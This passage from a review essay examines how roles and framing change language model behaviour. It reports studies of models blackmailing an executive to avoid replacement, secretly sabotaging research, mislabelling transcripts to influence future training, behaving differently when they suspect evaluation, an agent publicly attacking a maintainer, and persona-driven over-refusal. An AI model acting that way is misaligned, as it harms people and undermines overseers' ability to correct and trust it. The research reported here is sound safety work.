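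Two other results are hard to explain by genre alone. The rate of misaligned replies with financial advice fell from 39.7% with eight examples to 7.8% with 64, although a longer pattern should have a stronger effect. This test used only one set of examples, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt may be responsible. In the second result, instructions to continue the pattern produced misaligned replies 40.0% to 56.2% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt that described the advice as untrusted evidence, there were none in 105 attempts for each combination of subject and instruction. That fits the permission explanation, because a system prompt outranks a user's message, but the system prompt also identified the kind of text Gemini was reading, so genre may have contributed.

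The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, with a gap of 10.9 points for financial advice, and smaller still in Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, although one as small as Kimi's could easily go undetected with 32 replies per version.

Grok's replies also depended on where the advice appeared to come from. With a prompt to continue the pattern, 35.2% of its replies were misaligned when the financial advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but only 1.0% when the same advice appeared as output from a software tool. For Gemini, the source made little difference (52.4% and 44.8%). The explanation may therefore differ between models.

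### Naming the experiment

Famous experiments also follow a script, which models have probably read many times. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant has to say which of three lines matches another, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran this and four other classic experiments on language models. Each experiment had a named and an unnamed version. In the named version, the system prompt identified the experiment, for example by calling the model a participant in a replication of Asch's study. The unnamed version described the same exercise as a routine task. Each experiment also had a textbook form and a form with new content, such as strings of symbols in place of lines.

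The table shows four of the experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Gain–loss framing is a stronger preference for a safe option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains instead of losses. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a suggested number, and sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. Zero means no effect.

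| Experiment | Unnamed | Named | People (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity, textbook | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Conformity, new content | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Gain–loss framing, textbook | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Gain–loss framing, new content | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring, known facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost, textbook | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

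When gpt-oss-120B went along with the group, its reply gave the right answer and then replaced it with the group's. As with many falsehoods told in character, the prompt changed the answer without removing the knowledge. The model also exaggerated the role, conforming more than twice as often as people do.

Naming a study in the prompt might signal that a wrong answer harms nobody. That could make wrong answers more likely, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose the group's answer. Genre explains that choice better, because the model can reproduce how participants in Asch's study behave. Permission could also explain it, if the word "conformity" works as a hint to conform. Neither explains why naming the study had no effect for sunk cost, which is also a standard textbook finding.

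Mislabelling the task in the prompt would help to separate these possibilities. If a model still conformed when the prompt called the task a study of anchoring, the word "conformity" could not be the cause. Bose proposes this test but has not run it.

Two Llama models hardly conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt also described the model as cooperative and as valuing group harmony, which is close to telling it to agree. With that description and the experiment named, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but 3.8% of trials with symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling the original experiment, which used lines.

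The fifth experiment asked models to divide points between members of arbitrary groups, and gpt-oss-120B often refused. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were based on whether people preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when a coin flip assigned people to groups with nonsense names. Bose suggests that in the second case, naming the study made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. Lower apparent stakes would explain that drop well, but it amounts to only 15 replies out of 160.

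### What a model says about itself

An ordinary chat is also a kind of text with its own conventions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced how these conventions affect a model's statements about its own mind. The study mainly examined OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training.

Šekrst put ten statements about inner life into five frames and collected 25 replies to each combination. The frames were a bare question, a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question, a quoted sentence with a question about what had produced it, a third-person report, and a question preceded by a statement that the model had no inner life.

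During pre-training, the model could write a chatbot's lines in a story but did not answer as a chatbot by default. It seldom wrote as an AI in the first person, and 74% of the 765 times it did so across the saved versions were in the story frame. It did so in 0.8% of its answers to the bare question.

Post-training changed the model's default behaviour. Developers first trained the model on sample dialogues and then on pairs of replies marked as better and worse. The final model was also trained on tasks with checkable answers.

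| Replies | Pre-training only (%) | Sample dialogues (%) | Better and worse replies (%) | Final model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaks as an AI, all frames | 1.8 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| Affirms inner life, bare question | 30.0 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Denies it, bare question | 41.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| Denies it, after the prompt has denied it | 53.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Denies it, quoted sentence | 10.4 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

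The low rate for the quoted sentence is unsurprising, since the question in that frame was about the sentence, not the model. The 33.2-point gap between the bare question and the question after a denial is better evidence, because the model was asked the same thing both times. An instruction could also reverse the answer, as the permission explanation predicts. The final model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

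Genre also had a large effect. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat, the share of replies in which the final model spoke as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. The share of replies to the bare question that affirmed an inner life rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts. It wrote about an AI's life more often when the diary belonged to a fictional AI.

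Neither the model's denials nor its affirmations are good evidence about whether it has a mind. A larger assistant with more post-training might give steadier answers, but Šekrst did not test one.

### Telling a model that its crimes were real

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models that a simulated crime had happened, but only after the simulation was over. Eight models had planned crimes such as robbery, kidnapping and sabotage across 40 tasks. Their prompts described a security simulation, cast them as attackers and told them to propose even harmful actions, on the grounds that this would reveal security problems. Genre, permission and low stakes could each explain why a model would comply with such a prompt, so the planned crimes alone don't show which explanation is right.

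Given the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more force or destruction than the task required in 5.0% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 23.3%. The frame alone therefore doesn't determine how violent the story becomes.

After each selected run, the researchers showed the model its own action log and asked whether it had produced three listed actions and who had decided on them. Some prompts added that a user had since carried out the plan in the real world, and some of these also mentioned surveillance footage and other evidence. Another addition stated that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had formed the plan. The researchers also asked the model whether the claim about real events was credible.

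Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 4.5% without these additions to 73.2% with all of them. Sonnet was refusing to answer questions about the log, not to commit the crime, and the count includes replies in an invalid format. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even without the additions. The six models from other developers did not refuse under any prompt.

Sonnet almost never rated the claim of reality as credible, so a belief that people had been hurt probably doesn't explain its caution. The statement about responsibility also had nearly the same effect as the basic claim of reality, even though it didn't say that anything was real. On its own, it lowered the share of runs in which Sonnet acknowledged all three actions by 52.7 percentage points, compared with 54.5 for the claim. The caution may instead have been a response to questions that seemed designed to assign blame.

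DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, rated the claim credible in 94.5% of runs when the prompt mentioned evidence, but still answered every time. A better test of how stakes affect behaviour would present the claim before the model acts and check that the model treats it as true.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, varied the consequences before the model acted, though not in a fictional frame. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with political surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant".

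When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with one label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said this about the opposite label, the error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the consequences stated in a prompt can change a model's behaviour.

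This result may not apply widely. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in only 1.1% to 14.4% of calls in the first condition. The researchers also chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

### Blackmail in runs the model called real

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, reports the best-known experiments on this question. It placed 16 models in the role of "Alex", an AI that managed email at a fictional company. In one scenario, Alex read emails showing that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. No prompt asked for blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

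In a separate experiment, the system prompt instructed Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Anthropic ran this version 500 times.

| What the model said | Runs | Blackmail (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is a real deployment | 107 | 55.1 |
| This is an evaluation | 324 | 6.5 |
| No decision | 69 | Not given |

The blackmail was far less common in the runs that the model called an evaluation, though it should have been more common there if low stakes were the main reason for it. Anthropic suggests that artificial tests may therefore underestimate how badly a model would behave in a real setting.

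That is possible, but the runs are grouped by what the model wrote about whether the scene was real. If it was already heading towards blackmail, it might have written that the scene was real because this fit the story. It might also have behaved well in the other runs because it expected a grader to approve. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions, so these results can't establish what Opus 4 believed.

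The added notice, which asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, also seems to have made blackmail less likely even when the model decided that the scene was real. Without the notice, the blackmail rate was at least 86% in the main versions of the scenario, whereas the overall rate with it would have been 29.8% even if all 69 undecided runs had ended in blackmail.

Lynch and colleagues found no such pattern in a newer model. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro run experiments for an AI research project it had previously objected to, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the other 8. The numbers are too small to rule out a difference, but suspecting a test clearly didn't stop the model from sabotaging the work. For their main case studies, the researchers chose runs in which the model didn't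 mention suspecting a test, though they noted that it might still have suspected one.

### Does the blackmail scenario read like a plot?

The scenario has a secret affair, an approaching deadline and only one apparent way out. Readers of a thriller would expect the affair to matter, and a model trained on fiction might write the scene they expect. Smith and colleagues raised the same doubt about the trading-bot test.

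Anthropic's description of the design partly supports this objection. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They implied that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic concludes that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour, but a character in a story without a conflict would also have no reason to blackmail anyone.

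Other critics blamed the instructions. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test that linked the model's self-preservation to a single line in the system prompt about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Another critic, 1a3orn, suggested that the prompt itself had made the model strategic and single-minded.

In a version of Anthropic's experiment with no assigned goal, where the replacement system had the same priorities as Alex, 12 of the 16 models still blackmailed Kyle at least once in 100 runs. Opus 4 did so in 86% of runs. But GPT-4.1's rate fell to zero, from 80% with an assigned goal, so the goal seems to have been essential for that model.

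The model's belief that it had permission doesn't explain the behaviour well either, because a model that acted only on that belief should have stopped when told blackmail wasn't allowed. When Anthropic added an explicit rule against using personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

The more practical reply is that the behaviour is still unsafe if a plot-like scene causes it. If an agent has access to a real email account and its inbox resembles a thriller, any threat it sends will reach a real person. Walls makes the related point that many real prompts will be badly written and one careless line can change what a model does. The objection is stronger against the rates, because few inboxes contain all the elements of this plot, so 96% can't be read as the chance of blackmail in an ordinary office.

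In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real case of this kind. It has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the rates for Opus 4 don't describe its current models. Lynch and colleagues do describe a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected.

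## Tone, toxicity and stereotypes in assigned characters

The most obvious effect of a role is usually on the model's tone. Researchers agree on this even when they disagree about how roles affect accuracy. An expert role can make an answer more detailed and professional, but other roles can lead to insults, prejudice or avoidable mistakes.

Whether a toxic or stereotyped reply is a fault depends on what the user asked for. If a novelist asks for a bigoted innkeeper and the innkeeper insults travellers, the model has portrayed the character faithfully. If the novelist asks only for an elderly innkeeper and the model makes her forgetful, it has added a stereotype. If the innkeeper then has to add up a bill and the model gets the sum wrong, it has become less accurate without being asked to. The stereotype may cause the error, if the model treats old people as unable to add.

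### ChatGPT as a dictator, a boxer and a bad person

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in 90 roles. Of these, 69 were well-known figures such as politicians, dictators, journalists and athletes; 12 were common names from six countries; and nine were descriptions such as "a good person". The researchers used the system prompt to tell the model to speak exactly like the person, then asked it about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions.

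Perspective API, an automatic classifier of rude and disrespectful comments, scored each reply from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated how likely the model was to answer a request for something toxic instead of declining.

| Role | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 |
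| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Athletes | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Scores also varied within these groups. Among male politicians, they ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon.

An ordinary user would have seen less toxicity, because the main prompts asked the model to "say something bad" about each subject and the researchers kept only the most toxic of five replies. When the prompt was "Say something about", the average toxicity score across roles fell from 0.28 to 0.17, although more than 8% of responses still scored above 0.5.

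The score for "a bad person" mostly reflects faithful portrayal, since the researchers had asked for a bad person saying something bad. A developer might still want to prevent such output, because the insults would reach real readers.

Portrayals of real people are harder to judge. When assigned the role of Muhammad Ali, ChatGPT mocked the members of a profession as having no real skills or talent. Ali's taunting of opponents is no evidence that he held this opinion, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that such replies could defame the person portrayed. They also had an older OpenAI model rate each figure as good or bad, and ChatGPT's replies tended to be more toxic when it played figures with worse ratings (a correlation of 0.7). This could mean that ChatGPT's biases about people shaped its portrayals, but accurate portrayals of cruel people would produce the same correlation.

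### Harsher or milder than the original

Researchers can judge a portrayal better when they have a record of the person's own writing. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models wrote replies in the style of real Twitter users. Gemini models that had seen a user's past comments often wrote toxic replies, and did so more often than people did. Their replies tended to be about as toxic as the user's most toxic posts, which makes them caricatures, more toxic than a faithful portrayal would need to be.

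Models can also play characters too mildly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) concludes that safety training makes models worse at playing convincing villains. Kate from *East of Eden*, who is cruel and manipulative, was among the characters that lost the most points. A novelist wouldn't consider a gentler Kate an improvement, even though she would score better on a toxicity test.

Newer models can still play characters with nasty values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters and consistently scored low on care and fairness. The questionnaire doesn't measure insults, so the results don't show whether the toxicity levels of 2023 persist.

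The effects of a role can also change during a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with a role at first complied with more harmful requests than the baseline and refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, their compliance with harmful requests fell towards the baseline, but they refused harmless requests even more often. A safety test that covers only the first few turns would therefore overestimate how often these models comply with harmful requests later in a conversation, and underestimate how often they refuse harmless ones.

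A role can even affect a model's ratings of offensiveness. Luz de Araujo and Roth found wide variation across 162 roles and report that GPT-3.5 rated tweets as much less offensive and racist when it played a comedian than in any other role.

### Lower scores with a demographic identity

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested whether assigning a model an identity irrelevant to a question changes its answer. They gave the June 2023 version of ChatGPT 19 identities based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics. The 24 sets of questions covered 22 MMLU subjects, reasoning about sport, and programming. They wrote three versions of the role prompt for each identity and ran each version three times. The baseline was "a human", which scored about the same as giving the model no role.

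Accuracy fell most for "a physically-disabled person" and "a religious person", by an average of more than 35% of the baseline score. The largest fall was 69% of the baseline, for the religious person on college chemistry. The model did significantly worse as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person on 23 of the 24 sets.

The characters "a man", "a woman" and "a Caucasian person" showed no significant fall overall. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee found a related pattern in five models, which seemed to treat a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born Caucasian person as the default.

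ChatGPT often gave its assigned identity as a reason for not answering. As a disabled person, it replied that it could not do mathematical calculations, and as a religious person, that it lacked the knowledge to answer a physics question. Such replies made up 58% of the errors for the disabled person and 49% for the religious person, but less than 11% for the political, racial and gender identities.

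Leaving out those questions narrowed the gaps but did not close them. On college maths, for example, the model still scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly, its answer was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

The role prompts were partly responsible for this behaviour. One included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two included instructions to stay true to the identity. These instructions explain why ChatGPT guessed at a level of ability, but nothing in the prompts implied that disabled people can't do maths. That stereotype came from the model, and it made the model less competent, which a user who wanted a correct answer had not asked for.

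Gupta and colleagues tried telling the model not to refuse, to avoid stereotypes, or to treat the role as being as competent as any human, but these instructions did little to reduce the bias. The last one widened the gap between the atheist and the religious person. Adding a relevant job to the identity, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the bias, but a developer would have to know the subject of each question in advance. A general instruction to assume expertise worked less well.

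With the June version of ChatGPT, 80% of the identities had a significant fall on at least one of the 24 sets, compared with 100% for the November version and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo. These percentages exaggerate the problem because the worst of many results can look significant by chance, as with the twelve names that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested. With 24 sets, this could happen to as many as 46% of harmless identities. Chance can't explain ChatGPT's largest falls, but the 42% for GPT-4-Turbo is weak evidence by itself.

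### Do these effects persist in newer models?

Kang, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, used the same role prompts to assign occupations. When GPT-3.5 played an artist, its accuracy on college physics fell from 54.3% to 28.2%, and it declined to answer 40.4% of the questions. Even when it played a biologist, it declined 22.4% of them. This suggests that the instruction to mirror a role's abilities caused some of the refusals that Gupta and colleagues saw.

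Llama-3-8B responded differently to the artist role. It mostly stayed in character, acknowledging the limits of the role in 67% of its replies on physics, but it declined only 2.6% of the questions and its accuracy fell by just 4.3 points.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals in 16 open models assigned 15 demographic identities. The table shows how often an older and a newer model from each family refused to rate how offensive a text was.

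| Family | Older model | Refusals (%) | Newer model | Refusals (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Llama 2 13B | 87.4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 0.2 | Gemma 2 9B | 13.2 |

Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the time even without an assigned identity, so the identity wasn't responsible for all of these refusals. For Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B, though, the identity accounted for nearly every refusal. On average, the Black and white identities produced the most refusals and the able-bodied identity produced the fewest.

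The Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models refused less than 0.1% of the time on a logical inference task, which is closer to what Gupta and colleagues tested. But the prompts asked how a person with the identity would classify a text and did not assign the identity to the model. Zahraei and colleagues found that such third-person wording lowers refusals on sensitive questions, so a role prompt might have produced more. The study may also have overcounted refusals, because its program counted any reply that began with "No," as one, and that is a natural way to start answering "Would a Black person classify this text as offensive?"

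Newer evidence on accuracy is harder to interpret. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, assigned 23 identities and occupations to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B and had them carry out tasks such as shopping, querying databases and playing a card game. With six racial and geographic identities, card-game scores fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and identity. The largest fall was 26.2 points, for DeepSeek-V3 as a person from Africa. On the other four tests, none of these identities changed a score by more than 6.3 points.

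Cao and colleagues interpret the changes as signs of human-like stereotypes. But Qwen3 had its worst card-game result with the white identity and GPT-4o-mini with the American one, and no familiar stereotype predicts either result. The role prompt also added a short exchange, absent from the baseline, in which the model offered to answer questions. This exchange could have affected the model's play regardless of identity. A neutral identity, such as the "human" that Gupta and colleagues used, would have tested this.

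Some of the apparent stereotypes also depend on very few tasks. GPT-4o-mini did worse at household tasks when assigned the role of a man, which the researchers link to beliefs about men and housework. Scores on that test moved in steps of two points, which suggests that it had 50 tasks and that the drop amounted to about three of them. The researchers report no significance tests.

Chen and colleagues found a similarly general drop in performance when they gave models personality traits. All ten settings, including opposites such as high and low extraversion, lowered scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Since opposite traits both lowered scores, the meaning of the trait can't be the whole explanation.

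Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested whether the same identities keep coming out worst. They ran 41 roles on five small open models, with four wordings of the role, four of the question and three levels of randomness, which makes 48 settings. The best and worst roles differed between a stable setting and an unstable one, in every model. The researchers also calculated, for each role:

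consistency = questions right in all 48 settings / questions right in at least one setting

Qwen2.5-7B's average consistency was only 42%, although its accuracy typically differed by one point between settings. Consistency is a demanding measure, because a model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would get it right in all 48 settings only 38% of the time. Still, one experiment in which a group scores worst is poor evidence that the model is biased against that group.

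On the evidence so far, frequent refusals like those seen in 2023 have largely disappeared from newer Llama and Qwen models. Smaller changes in accuracy remain, but it is unclear how many come from stereotypes. None of these follow-up studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Stereotypes in opinions and life stories

Stereotypes are harder to identify when a question has no right answer. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and other models filled in questionnaires as disabled people. The models gave these characters less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Disabled people have lower average incomes in many countries, so the lower incomes in the answers may partly reflect real disadvantage. The answers become stereotypes if a model exaggerates the gap or applies it to nearly every disabled character.

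A clearer case is a model that replaces what the user specified with a stereotype, which also makes the portrayal unfaithful. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked models for characters with particular views. According to *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), the models sometimes gave a character the attitude associated with its demographic group instead of the one requested.

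An assigned identity can also have almost no effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt barely changed a small model's predictions of survey answers. On one question, two age groups' actual answers differed by 11 points, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7. Such a model avoids exaggerating group differences, but it also can't represent them.

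### Four ways to support a carer

A role can carry risks even when it involves no unpleasant character or demographic group. In *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real messages from online communities for dementia carers. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the small medical model MedGemma answered each message in four roles. Inform explains the evidence, Coach recommends concrete next steps, Relate offers reassurance and shared experience, and Listen reflects the carer's feelings back without directing them.

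GPT-5-nano checked the replies against a list of risks that clinicians had helped to write, including inaccurate information, overconfidence, stigma, inattention and uncritical agreement. A risk score of 0.10 roughly means that it flagged a tenth of the items, regardless of how serious they were. Separately, 125 people rated a sample of replies from 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings for safety and trustworthiness, then each model's risk score on requests for both information and emotional support.

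| Condition | Trust | GPT-4o-mini risk | Llama risk | MedGemma risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 3.89 | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.152 |
| Summary of sources | 4.07 | 0.076 | 0.219 | 0.189 |
| Inform | 4.11 | 0.069 | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| Coach | 4.03 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.244 |
| Relate | 4.02 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Listen | 3.45 | 0.097 | 0.083 | 0.274 |

People trusted Inform most, but its lead over Coach and Relate was less than a tenth of a point, too small to be reliable with about 185 ratings per condition. Coach had the highest average risk across the three models (0.168), followed by Listen (0.151), Inform (0.104) and Relate (0.101).

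Goel and colleagues conclude that people find directive and informative roles more helpful and trustworthy despite their higher risk. This fits Coach, which had the best overall rating and was one of the two riskiest roles on every model. It fits Inform less well, because Inform was less risky than no role on two of the three models. The comparison with no role is also uneven, because only the four roles came with retrieved medical information.

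Listen had the lowest ratings on every question, including 2.66 for helpfulness. This is partly because the model played the role faithfully, and a listener who holds back advice will seem unhelpful to someone who wants to know what to do. The raters were members of the general public, and people who care for someone with dementia might value being listened to more.
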